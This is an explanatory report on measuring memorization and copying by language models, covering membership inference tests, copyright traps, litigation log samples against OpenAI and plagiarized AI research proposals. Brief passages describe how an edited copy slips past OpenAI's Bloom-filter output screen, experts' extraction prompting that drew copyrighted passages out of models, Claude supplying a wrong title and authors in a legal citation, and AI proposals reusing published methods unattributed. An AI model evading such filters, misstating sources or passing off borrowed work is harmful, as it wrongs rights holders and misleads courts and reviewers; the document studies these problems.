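Perplexity, which helped researchers rank GPT-2's outputs, is the product of the probabilities of a text's $n$ tokens, raised to the power $-1/n$. The table shows the perplexity of three five-word examples, with invented probabilities and one token per word.

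| Text | Probability of each word | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The lighthouse swallowed its keeper", new to the model | 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.2, 0.05 | 0.00000001 | 40 |
| The same sentence, memorized | 0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.9 | 0.06 | 1.7 |
| "Once upon a time there" | 0.1, 0.8, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.06 | 1.7 |

A perplexity of 1.7 on the sentence about a lighthouse swallowing someone suggests that the model was trained on it, because such an unusual sentence would otherwise be hard to predict. The same perplexity on the fairy-tale opening does not suggest this, because clichés are easy to predict, as are numbered lists and legal boilerplate.

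Language models mostly write by choosing probable words, so nearly everything a model writes will have low perplexity under that same model, whether or not it is memorized. A fair test compares the perplexity of a suspicious output with that of the model's other outputs on similar prompts, not with that of novels or newspaper articles.

Averaging over all the tokens can also hide evidence of memorization. In the lighthouse sentence, "swallowed" carries far more information than "its". *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) looks only at tokens where the model's first guess is wrong, on the grounds that any competent model predicts the easy ones. An older test, Min-K%, averages over only the least probable tokens in the text, often the lowest 20%.

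### Comparison with a second model

As with GPT-2, a comparison with a second model can distinguish the lighthouse sentence from the fairy-tale opening. If the second model was not trained on the lighthouse sentence, its perplexity on it might be 40, compared with 1.7 for the first model, a ratio of about 23. For "Once upon a time there", both models would score about 1.7, so the ratio would be about 1.

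A suitable second model is hard to find. It should have trained on the same kind of text but on largely different documents, according to Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* Developers tend to collect everything they can from the same web, so their training sets overlap. Most of the models that Duan and colleagues tried worked poorly, and combining all of them did not help. If both models memorized a passage, the ratio stays near 1 and the test misses the copy. A high ratio can also mislead, for example when the second model is bad at legal prose, so an overseer would need to know the usual ratio for texts of the same type.

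### Agreement across repeated samples

Many commercial services return text without probabilities. A reviewer can instead give the model the first half of the suspicious passage several times and compare the continuations with the second half. *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) explains that the share of samples in which a text appears approximates the probability that the model generates it.

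Llama 1 13B completes the *Great Gatsby* passage verbatim one time in seven, so ten samples would contain the exact text at least twice about 43% of the time. Two samples of original prose would practically never agree for 50 tokens, although two samples of a software licence might. The test also requires random sampling, because a system that always picks the most probable token will produce identical samples whatever it is writing.

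Because exact agreement is rare, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) also counts partial overlaps between the samples and the real continuation. It reports results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data, so guessing gives 0.5. On Wikipedia articles, the method reached 0.64 for two versions of GPT-3.5, and more samples tended to improve the score. GPT-4o was harder to test than the older models.

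Sampling is also slow. In *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack* (2024), one sampling method took roughly 20 days on a single model size, while a method that reads probabilities directly took about two days for all sizes.

### Early successes and a problem with dates

Hallinan and colleagues' method is a form of membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. The privacy researchers who developed these tests call them attacks. In 2023, one group reported a high AUC of 0.86 for the open model OpenLLaMA, and another reported 0.88 for GPT-3. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) applied both groups' methods to books in the training data of a smaller model, CroissantLLM, and reported AUCs of only 0.513 and 0.524.

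Duan and colleagues tested five methods on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. No method scored above 0.6 on any type of text except computer code, where the best reached about 0.72. They give two main reasons. The first is that large models are trained on most texts only about once, among billions of tokens, which leaves little trace. The second is that other text overlaps with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia articles held out of training also appeared in the training data.

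Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, show that much of the earlier tests' apparent success could have come from the test sets. The Wikipedia set, for example, used pages written before 2017 as training texts and pages written after the start of 2023 as non-training texts. Das and colleagues ignored the language model and checked whether a page mentioned a date in 2023 or later. This caught 52.3% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-training texts. The best published attack had caught 43.2%. A simple classifier that looked only at which words appeared in a page caught 94.7%.

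Narrowing the gap in dates did not remove the problem. Research papers from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a marker used in submissions to a computer vision conference. A method that never queried the model did better than the best published attack on all eight test sets that Das and colleagues examined.

The result for books is less decisive. The word-based classifier scored 91.4%, above the published 88%, but it fell to 80.3% when no author appeared in both its training and test data. The published score may therefore partly reflect a real signal from the model, though a better word-based classifier might reach 88% even without shared authors.

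*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison. It takes a Pythia model partway through its training and compares texts the model had already processed with texts still to come. The developers had shuffled the data, so the two groups should differ only by chance, and classifiers without access to the model could not tell them apart. The six published attacks could not either, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513 on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

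Code may be an exception. In *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024), a classifier with no access to the model reached an AUC of 0.79 on code, not far below the best attack's 0.85. But at a low false-positive rate, the best attack identified about 60% of the training files, while the classifier identified none.

### Can such a test prove training?

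Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that better attacks would not solve the problem. To accuse a developer, a rights holder must show how often the test would flag the text if the model had not trained on it. Measuring that rate would mean retraining the model without the text, probably many times, which nobody outside the developer can do.

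Rights holders could use substitutes, but each has a weakness. Newer texts differ in date and topic. Texts from just before and just after the training cutoff are more alike, but if the developer collected that source a year earlier, neither group was in the training data.

Unpublished drafts can also mislead a reviewer, although they seem to avoid both problems. In a thought experiment by Zhang and colleagues, J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have written about Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data. The model will still predict the published text more easily than the Leo Osborne version, because it was trained on encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. The test would wrongly indicate that the model had been trained on the books.

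This objection also applies in principle to the newer novels that Cooper and colleagues used as controls, but it matters much less there because the results did not depend much on the exact threshold. Zhang and colleagues themselves accept the extraction of long passages as sound evidence. Their argument weakens a verdict most when the verdict depends on a small difference in scores, as it usually does in membership inference.

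In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership tests often wrongly flag texts or images that merely resemble a training example. They imagine an auditor presenting such a test to a judge or jury. The accused company could challenge the result by running the test on items similar to the disputed one and showing that it wrongly flags them.

### Stronger attacks

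Defenders of membership inference reply that the failed attacks were weak. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced the likelihood ratio attack, which compares the target model with many reference models, some trained with the disputed text and some without. It was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates, which are the rates that matter for accusations. But training that many reference models is extremely expensive when the target is a large language model.

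Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models of up to a billion parameters for a membership inference attack in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). The attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under realistic training conditions. For one model, the AUC reached 0.797, but only after ten passes through the data.

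Of the 1,000 texts that scored highest on one model, 713 were training data. Half of all candidates were training data, so a place among the top 1,000 multiplied the odds that a text was in the training set by only about 2.5. None of those 713 texts was practical to extract. The easiest would have taken some 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Detecting that a model trained on a text therefore does not show that the model can reproduce it.

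Tests work better on fine-tuned models, which developers train further on a smaller collection. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 for its method, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier method. Both methods compare the target with a reference model, and methods that don't use a reference model scored near 0.6.

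Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, come closest to answering Zhang and colleagues. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of an OLMo 2 model's training before the chatbot stage, using the same data in the same order, but replaced 0.2% of the data chunks. To choose the new material, they paired documents by source, length and difficulty and inserted one from each pair at random. The released OLMo 2 model, trained almost identically but without the inserted documents, served as the comparison.

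One exposure to a document lowered its perplexity by only about 2%. The AUC was 0.767, yet at a 1% false-positive rate the test caught just 3.8% of the inserted documents. A refined score raised this to 8.8%. If one document in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99% of the original test's flags would have been wrong. Repetition made a large difference for research papers:

| Times the paper appeared | Papers caught at 1% false positives |
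|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

Each row for repeated papers is based on about 100 pairs, so its figures are rough. Documents inserted early in this stage had kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of it, although 89% of the average effect then survived the further training that turns the model into a chatbot.

Even this experiment supports part of the critics' case. Training on research papers also made other research papers, which the model had never seen, easier to predict, and this gain was larger than the additional effect of training on a particular paper. Without a comparison to similar unseen papers, a reviewer would mistake the model's familiarity with the genre for evidence that it had seen the text.

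Evidence about a whole collection is much better. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting training at the usual 5% significance level. They needed 14 pairs when the reference model was retrained on the same data in another order, and 87 when it was the published model from before this training stage. A reviewer with one strange paragraph can't supply that many pairs, but a newspaper with thousands of articles could if it also had comparable unpublished articles.

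Another response is to limit the share of flags that are wrong. In *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) present an add-on for existing attacks that they say guarantees such a limit. The limit does not make a weak signal stronger. When Banaei and colleagues aimed to keep wrong flags to 5% with a standard procedure, their original test identified no training documents, even when half of the candidates were members. Only the refined score found any, and it found few (about 54 out of 4,832).

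### The ranking test

A rights holder can avoid most of these problems by planning ahead. Mapmakers used to add a fictitious street or town to a map so that they could recognise a copy. The equivalent for a language model is a random sequence, often called a canary or a copyright trap:

1. Generate 1,000 sequences by the same random process.
2. Pick one at random, publish it with the work and keep the other 999 secret.
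3. When a model comes out, measure its perplexity on all 1,000.
4. Rank them from lowest to highest.

The reasoning is the same as for Cooper and colleagues' 999 control passages: if the model never trained on the published sequence, that sequence is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. If it comes in at place $k$ out of $N$, the p-value, or probability of ranking at least that high by chance, is

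$$p = \frac{k}{N}.$$

First place gives $p = 1/1{,}000 = 0.001$, and third place gives 0.003. Zhang and colleagues accept this test because the rights holder made the random choice and knows exactly which alternatives were possible. The Harry Potter problem does not arise either, because other texts, such as fan fiction, don't draw on a random string.

The probability that the developer is innocent depends on the prior odds as well as the p-value, so a p-value of 0.001 does not mean a one in 1,000 chance of innocence. As with GEMA's repeated prompts, a publisher who tries many models or several scoring methods and reports the best result is more likely to succeed by chance.

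Other sources of randomness can serve the same purpose. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the shuffled order of a developer's training data to test whether someone else built on its model. Models tend to remember examples seen later in training better, so a model derived from the developer's should show a trace of that order, while an independent model should not. In tests on more than 40 derived models, the p-value was at most about one in 100 million for all but six.

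### How many copies a trap needs

The ranking test limits false accusations but doesn't ensure that a trap works. Meeus and colleagues inserted computer-generated sequences into thousands of public-domain books in the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. The table shows the AUC for their best method, which compares CroissantLLM with a second model.

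| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only long traps repeated many times left a clear trace, even though the model was trained on each book twice. Traps made of unusual text were easier to detect. Among the longest and most repeated traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable sequences to about 0.8 for the least predictable.

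An AUC of 0.748 is still modest for a single trap. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a trap of this strength would rank first among 1,000 only about 2% of the time. Averaging the scores of about 18 traps, each in its own book, would reach $p = 0.001$ about 80% of the time.

A thousand copies of a 100-token trap add up to 100,000 tokens, about the length of an average book in the experiment, and no novelist would accept that much added text. A news site could spread the copies over many pages and hide them from readers. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a common web crawler picks up such hidden text.

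Larger models may need fewer copies. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) looked for hashes, long random-looking codes that nobody had planted but that sometimes appear in posts on the question-and-answer network StackExchange. They could reliably detect these hashes in BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, if they had occurred at least 90 times in its training data. They also tried replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, a change that readers can't see but that affects how a model splits words into tokens.

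### Deduplication

The repetition that makes traps detectable also makes them easy to remove, because developers often deduplicate their data by deleting repeated text. Some delete only repeated documents, which leaves a trap inside a book untouched. Others keep only one copy of any repeated run of 50 tokens or more. This would reduce a 100-token trap that appeared 1,000 times to a single appearance, and Meeus and colleagues' AUC for traps that appeared once was 0.550.

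Deduplication can remove identical copies of a trap, so Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested slightly different copies in *Mosaic Memory*. They put ten copies of a 100-token trap into a book and fine-tuned CroissantLLM on it. Identical copies gave an AUC of 0.90. Changing four tokens in each additional copy lowered it only to 0.87, while a single copy gave 0.59. If the changes are spread evenly, the copies no longer share a run of 50 tokens, so exact deduplication misses them. The fine-tuning used 100 books, and traps are much easier to detect in that setting than in a full training run. The figures therefore show how well varied copies work compared with identical ones, but not how many copies a publisher would need. A developer who knows about such traps could also look for near-duplicates or strip out hidden text.

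*STAMP Your Content* (2025) marks a work through its wording, without inserting odd strings. A writer has a language model rephrase the work several times, each time with a different watermark, which uses a secret key to slightly favour certain words. The writer then publishes one version and keeps the others private. If a model later assigns higher probability to the published wording across many documents, a paired statistical test can detect it. Since all versions have the same meaning, general knowledge of the subject should not make any of them more probable, but quotations from the published version could. Writers who care about their sentences may also not want a machine to rewrite them.

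All of these methods must be in place before a work is published, so they cannot help with the books and articles that existing models have already trained on. An overseer also cannot run a ranking test without the rights holder, because only the rights holder knows which sequence was published and which were withheld. Even if the published sequence ranked first, that would show that the model had trained on text containing the trap, but not that a particular output came from the surrounding work.

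## Twenty million ChatGPT conversations: estimating how often copying happens

Traps and membership tests can show what a model trained on, but not how often its users receive copied text. An overseer needs that base rate to know how much to trust a flag, and estimating it requires searching ordinary conversations. Experts for both sides did this in the New York copyright litigation against OpenAI.

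OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the news plaintiffs' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September. The plaintiffs are the New York Times, the Daily News and its sister papers, Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. OpenAI repeated the figure in a brief of 23 October, which PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarizes. These numbers are still one party's account, since the judge had not ruled as of 2 November, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

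### How the sample came about

The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost, and the parties settled on 20 million. OpenAI then wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, but in January 2026 Judge Stein upheld an order to produce all 20 million, as National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports.

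In a letter to the court during that dispute, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the publishers' own expert expected only 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, to contain relevant outputs. OpenAI concluded that the rest were irrelevant. But calculating a rate also requires the conversations that contain no copying, and OpenAI's own figure of 24 in 20 million now depends on them.

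The publishers consider the sample unreliable. In a July motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say that OpenAI deleted and replaced over a million of the selected conversations (5%), then replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the total at about 10%, although 731,402 is 3.7% of the sample. They also say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" reproduction of their work. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterized events and were complaining about routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

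Replacing 10% of the sample would probably not change the result much. If the 18 million original conversations contain about 22 of the 24 cases, the two million that were replaced would have to contain 26 to double the total. That is 13 per million, about eleven times the rate in the other 18 million. People may be more likely to delete a chat in which they got a paywalled article, but an elevenfold difference would be surprising. The publishers' other complaint is harder to answer. They say OpenAI also destroyed billions of conversations that users had deleted or chosen not to save, and a sample of what remained cannot represent those.

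### The margin of error

Twenty-four in 20 million is 1.2 per million, or 0.00012%. Another random sample of the same size would contain a slightly different number of cases. If the expected number is $\lambda$ and the cases are independent, the probability of finding exactly $k$ follows the Poisson distribution:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}.$$

The 95% confidence interval for the expected number of cases runs from 15.4 to 35.7. An expected number of 15.4 would give a 2.5% chance of seeing 24 or more cases, and 35.7 would give a 2.5% chance of seeing 24 or fewer. Dividing by 20 million conversations gives a rate of about 0.8 to 1.8 per million.

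The precision of the estimate depends on the number of cases found. For $k$ cases, the relative margin of error is roughly $1.96/\sqrt{k}$, which is 40% for 24 cases, however many conversations the expert searched.

Even at this low rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 cases, with a range of roughly 800 to 1,800. OpenAI says elsewhere that the 20 million conversations contain 95 million outputs, so the rate per output is about 0.25 per million. This is the relevant figure for an auditor who samples single outputs.

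OpenAI also lists the rates that it says the publishers' experts found:

| Search | Rate | Per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | 0.00012% | 1.2 |
| Times and Daily News | 0.00011% | 1.1 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 0.2 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 0.08 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.02 |

These rates cannot all refer to the same 20 million conversations, because 0.02 per million would then come to only 0.4 of a conversation. OpenAI mentions 108 million conversations in total, presumably the sample plus two older collections of 78 million and 10 million that the publishers obtained later. The Intercept's rate would give about two cases in 108 million. A publisher with a small archive will have fewer matches than the Times, so the lower rates do not contradict the higher ones.

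### Concord v. Anthropic and the rule of three

Sample size was also in dispute in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a California case in which music publishers are suing over song lyrics used to train Claude. In 2025 the publishers wanted a larger sample of prompts and outputs than Anthropic offered. Anthropic supported its position with a declaration by Olivia Chen, one of its data scientists, who cited an article in *The American Statistician*. The publishers' lawyers could find no article with that title and those authors.

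The article existed, and the citation linked to it. Anthropic's lawyers explained that they had used Claude to format the citation, that Claude had supplied the wrong title and authors, and that their own check had missed the mistake. Reading the title on the linked page would have exposed it. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck the paragraph that relied on the citation and ordered a sample of five million prompt-output pairs. A federal district judge appeared open to Anthropic's fair use defence at a later hearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*.

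The article was about confidence intervals for rare events, where the margin of error has to be set relative to the rate. A margin of plus or minus 0.1 percentage points is more than 800 times OpenAI's rate, so it is less precise than it sounds.

Suppose that an expert searches five million records and finds nothing. That does not make the rate zero. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of finding no cases in $n$ independent records is

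$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

This falls to 5% when $np = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3$. With 95% confidence, the rate is therefore below

$$p < \frac{3}{n}.$$

This calculation, known as the rule of three, gives a limit of 0.6 per million for five million records. It also gave the limits for control songs in the GEMA case.

The table shows what samples of different sizes can establish if the true rate is 1.2 per million.

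| Records searched | Cases expected | Chance of finding none | Upper limit if none found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.2 | 30% | 3 per million |
| 5 million | 6 | 0.25% | 0.6 per million |
| 20 million | 24 | practically zero | 0.15 per million |
| 120 million | 144 | practically zero | 0.025 per million |

A sample of one million conversations would contain no copying nearly a third of the time. The 120 million conversations that the publishers first requested would have reduced the margin of error from about 40% to 16%, but would not have corrected any mistake in how the experts searched.

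### What counts as a case

OpenAI's expert looked for verbatim copies. Such a search may miss a copy with a few words changed, as in the New York Times review that borrowed from the Guardian. If a search finds only half of the copies, the true rate is twice the reported one, and the upper limit from the rule of three also doubles.

Redactions make an exact search miss more copied text. If a copied sentence of 30 words has a redacted name in the middle, the longest remaining match is about 15 words. OpenAI first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, and the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, called it "unusable". The News Plaintiffs say the version they received in January 2026 still concealed many names and web domains. An expert could measure how much the search misses by inserting a hundred known passages into other conversations, applying the same redactions and counting how many the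 search finds.

The search can also produce false positives. OpenAI gives 29 and 43 words as the longest verbatim passages that experts identified. Twenty-nine words is under 40 tokens, and Nasr and colleagues required 50. News articles often contain quotations, and a politician's 29-word statement may have reached the model through any newspaper that printed it. When the Times and the Daily News compare their articles with OpenAI's training data, they remove quoted material first, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The same precaution would make sense for outputs.

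The lawsuit offers a possible negative control. The publishers list more than 10.8 million works, but OpenAI says the publishers' own experts place only 6.3 million of them in the training data. An expert could count matches with the other 4.5 million separately. If those works matched as often as the rest, most of the matches would probably come from quotations, web searches or copies elsewhere in the training data. The control is imperfect because a model can learn an article from a reprint in the training data.

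A parallel case brought by authors shows how much the definition can matter. In its brief for that case, also titled *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), OpenAI says its expert searched the same 20 million conversations for 212 books and found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim cases. It says the authors' side found 31 cases in a larger, overlapping set of 108 million. The rates are about 0.7 and 0.3 cases per million conversations.

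If both sides had counted the same things, 14 of the 31 cases would be in the 20 million conversations and 17 in the other 88 million. Equal rates would put about six in the 20 million, and chance would produce 14 or more less than once in 1,000 times. So either the two sides used different criteria or the collections differ. Web browsing is one possible difference, because the News Plaintiffs say the older collections contain no conversations that used it. A match in the newer sample could therefore come from a page that ChatGPT had just opened, which would be copying but not memorization.

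All these searches cover only the works in the lawsuits, so they would miss a song lyric, a blog post or a passage from another newspaper, even if ChatGPT reproduced it in full.

### What the filter removes

The sample also leaves out copied text that OpenAI stopped before it reached a user. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and screens their outputs with a Bloom filter, a compact way of checking whether an item is on a stored list.

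The filter starts as a long row of zeros. For each text sequence on the list, several hash functions calculate positions in the row, and the program changes those positions to 1. To check a sequence in an output, the program calculates its positions in the same way. If any of them is still 0, the sequence is not on the list. If all are 1, it probably is, although other sequences may have set those positions by coincidence. With $m$ positions, $n$ stored sequences and $k$ hash functions, the false-positive rate is approximately

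$$\left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k.$$

With ten positions per sequence and seven hash functions, the filter has a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. It never misses a sequence on the list, but changing one word produces different positions, so an edited copy can pass. OpenAI says its list covers only a subset of the training text, chosen by testing which sequences the models were most likely to reproduce.

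A low rate in the logs may reflect an effective filter as much as a model that memorized little. If the filter stopped nine copies out of ten, a rate of 1.2 per million in the logs would mean that the model had produced 12 per million. Older logs could help to separate the two explanations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced the filter. One would expect more copying in them, so the lower rate that the authors' side found in the larger collection is puzzling. It is another reason to suspect that the two searches used different criteria.

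### Ordinary use and deliberate extraction

Experts on both sides also prompted the models themselves. OpenAI and its brief in the authors' case give these results:

| Who prompted | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert, asking about 710 random articles | Over 68,000 outputs | No reproduction |
| OpenAI's expert, trying to extract 19 articles | Over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
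| Experts for the Times, Daily News and Ziff Davis | Over 250 million prompts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of articles, and on average under 4.4% of the text of each |
| Authors' expert | Over 5.3 million prompts | A longest passage of 1,899 words, from *A Game of Thrones* |

The first result is weaker than it would be with 68,000 independent outputs, because repeated questions about one article are not independent. By the rule of three, a sample of 710 articles means that up to 0.42% of articles could still be reproduced under such prompts. At that rate, up to about 46,000 of 10.8 million works could be reproduced.

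Small percentages in the other rows also represent large amounts of text. The Times alone lists 6,030,928 articles, and 2.6% of those is about 157,000. The passage from *A Game of Thrones* is 0.62% of the novel, but nobody would produce 1,899 matching words by accident. In the logs, by contrast, the longest passage from any of the authors' books had 122 words.

Why do the logs contain so much less? A copy reaches a user only if the user asks for something that could draw it out, the model reproduces it and no safeguard stops it. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains such a request, the model reproduces the text one time in ten, and safeguards stop 88% of the copies. Then the rate is

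$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} \times 0.12 = 1.2 \text{ per million}.$$

If such requests became a hundred times more common, the rate would rise to 120 per million even if the model did not change. Extraction studies largely remove the effect of how often users make these requests, because the experts make the requests themselves. This makes them better evidence than logs of what a model has memorized, though logs are better evidence of what its users receive.

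OpenAI prefers evidence from ordinary use because part of its fair use defence is that ChatGPT does not replace the articles. It argues that people do not use ChatGPT to read old news, and that the publishers' experts relied on non-public models, special settings and copies of the articles they were trying to extract. It also compares those experts' 4.4% with the 16% of a book that experts extracted in the Google Books case, where the court found fair use. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), the law professor, who supports neither party, likewise argues that courts should look at outputs "under realistic conditions".

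The publishers answer that OpenAI deleted and altered the evidence of ordinary use. PPC Land reports that they are holding back their claims about OpenAI's outputs until the court decides on sanctions. Much of their case does not depend on outputs. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) gives their main complaint as OpenAI's copying of whole articles to train its models. Deliberate prompting helps them because it can show that a model retained an article even if no user in the sample requested it.

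OpenAI's argument is reasonable on market harm, but it does not show that the models have memorized little. The results from 250 million targeted prompts are also almost no help in estimating how often an ordinary user receives a copied article.

One of OpenAI's figures is directly relevant to reviewers who lack the original. Its expert examined all 68 alleged reproductions in the parties' opening reports and concluded that a user would have recognised the source in 63 of them. In the other five, about 7%, the user would have had little reason to suspect copying. These are the expert's own judgments, though OpenAI says nobody has rebutted them.

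### Comparison with human writing

Aerni and colleagues measured copying in ordinary use by giving chatbots everyday tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, and searching the web for strings of 50 characters that matched the output. For some kinds of task, up to 15% of the models' text consisted of such matches, and in the worst cases an entire output matched text on the web.

The 15% figure is a share of text and the 0.00012% figure is a share of conversations, so they are compatible. A string of 50 characters is only eight or nine words, and the web contains far more text than the publishers' archives. But length alone does not explain the gap. In Aerni's study, 0.01% of outputs, or 100 per million, shared 1,000 characters with the web, while OpenAI's expert found matches in about 0.25 per million outputs, even though those matches were much shorter. The tasks and models differed,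 and some of the long strings may be free for anyone to copy, but an auditor should not use a rate for one group of publishers as the base rate for copying in general.

People doing the same tasks overlapped with the web far less than the models did, which suggests that much of the models' overlap goes beyond unavoidable common phrasing. Asking the models for original wording reduced the average overlap but did not eliminate the worst cases. People also copy sentences from newspapers without naming them, so a comparable baseline for the 24 conversations would be a search for the same articles in millions of emails or forum posts that people wrote themselves.

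## AI-written research proposals: borrowing that expert reviewers missed

The experts in the OpenAI case searched for matching words. A language model can also copy an author's method and describe it in new words. Neither a text search nor a reader who doesn't know the source is likely to detect this. Research proposals are an obvious place to look for it, because people judge them by their ideas.

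Si and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had specialists in language technology rate a shuffled mix of proposals by people and by an AI system. On average, the specialists rated the AI proposals as more novel. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told experts to assume that each document was plagiarized and to search for the source.

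The study's 13 experts, including Gupta, examined 50 AI-generated documents on 12 topics. Thirty-six were new proposals from Si and colleagues' system. The other 14 were examples that developers had chosen to publish, four from Si and colleagues and ten from the AI Scientist, a system that generates whole research papers. Twelve experts each received five of the new proposals and assessed the three closest to their own field. Gupta assessed ten of the 14 published examples. Assessing a single document often took more than an hour.

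Whenever an expert gave a score of 4 or 5, the researchers tried to have the supposed source's authors check the score, and changed it if those authors disagreed.

| Score | Meaning | Documents | Of these, checked by the source's authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Method matches existing work step by step | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | Much of the method comes from a few existing works | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Partial overlap | 16 | 4 |
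| 2 | Little overlap | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Completely novel | 2 | 0 |

The source authors checked 18 documents and lowered the scores of ten, four of them by two points or more. Six fell below 4, and the remaining 12 are the 24% that Gupta and Pruthi report as plagiarized. Including the six high-scoring documents that no source author checked raises the figure to 36%. If source authors had also lowered a third of those six below 4, the figure would be 32%.

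With 50 documents, the 95% confidence interval around the 24% rate runs from about 13% to 38%. The documents were also not a random sample. Five of the 12 confirmed cases were among the 14 published examples. Among the 36 new proposals, 7 were confirmed cases, or 19%.

### One proposal and its source

"Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification" is one of the four examples that Si and colleagues published. It proposes estimating how far to trust a language model's answer by asking the same question several times and checking how well the answers support one another. Lin and colleagues had described such a method in 2023 in *Generating with Confidence*.

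| Step | AI-generated proposal | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generate five varied solutions | Generate several responses |
| 2 | Ask the model how far each pair of solutions agree and support each other | Calculate a similarity score for each pair |
| 3 | Build a "resonance graph" from these judgements | Treat each response as a node and define a "weighted adjacency matrix" |
| 4 | Compute a "resonance score" from how central the solutions are in the graph | Use the average distance from the centre as the measure of uncertainty |
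| 5 | Calibrate the score on a validation set | Note that the scores could easily be calibrated |

A weighted adjacency matrix is a table of how strongly each pair of points in a graph is connected, so the third step is essentially the same under two names. The document received a 5, and Lin and colleagues agreed. Yet in the sentences that Gupta and Pruthi set side by side, the two texts never share more than two words in a row, so an exact-match search with a 50-token threshold could not find the source.

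Some of the five matches are stronger evidence than others. Many methods sample several answers and calibrate a score at the end, and the shared order means little because answers must be generated before they can be compared. The most distinctive match is turning the agreement between answers into a graph and estimating uncertainty from its shape. Even there the details differ, since the proposal suggests PageRank, a method for ranking the nodes of a network, where Lin and colleagues use distance. "One-to-one" therefore slightly overstates the similarity, but a researcher who knew Lin's paper would still find it hard to justify leaving it out.

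The match also does not show how the method got into the proposal. The model may have learned it from the paper during training. Si and colleagues' system also searches the literature, and the model may have copied the method from the results despite being instructed not to. It may also have assembled the method from standard parts. As with Preston's review, the correct explanation matters more to an auditor than to an editor. Copyright does not cover ideas or methods, so a proposal like this one probably does not infringe it.

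### Why the first reviewers missed it

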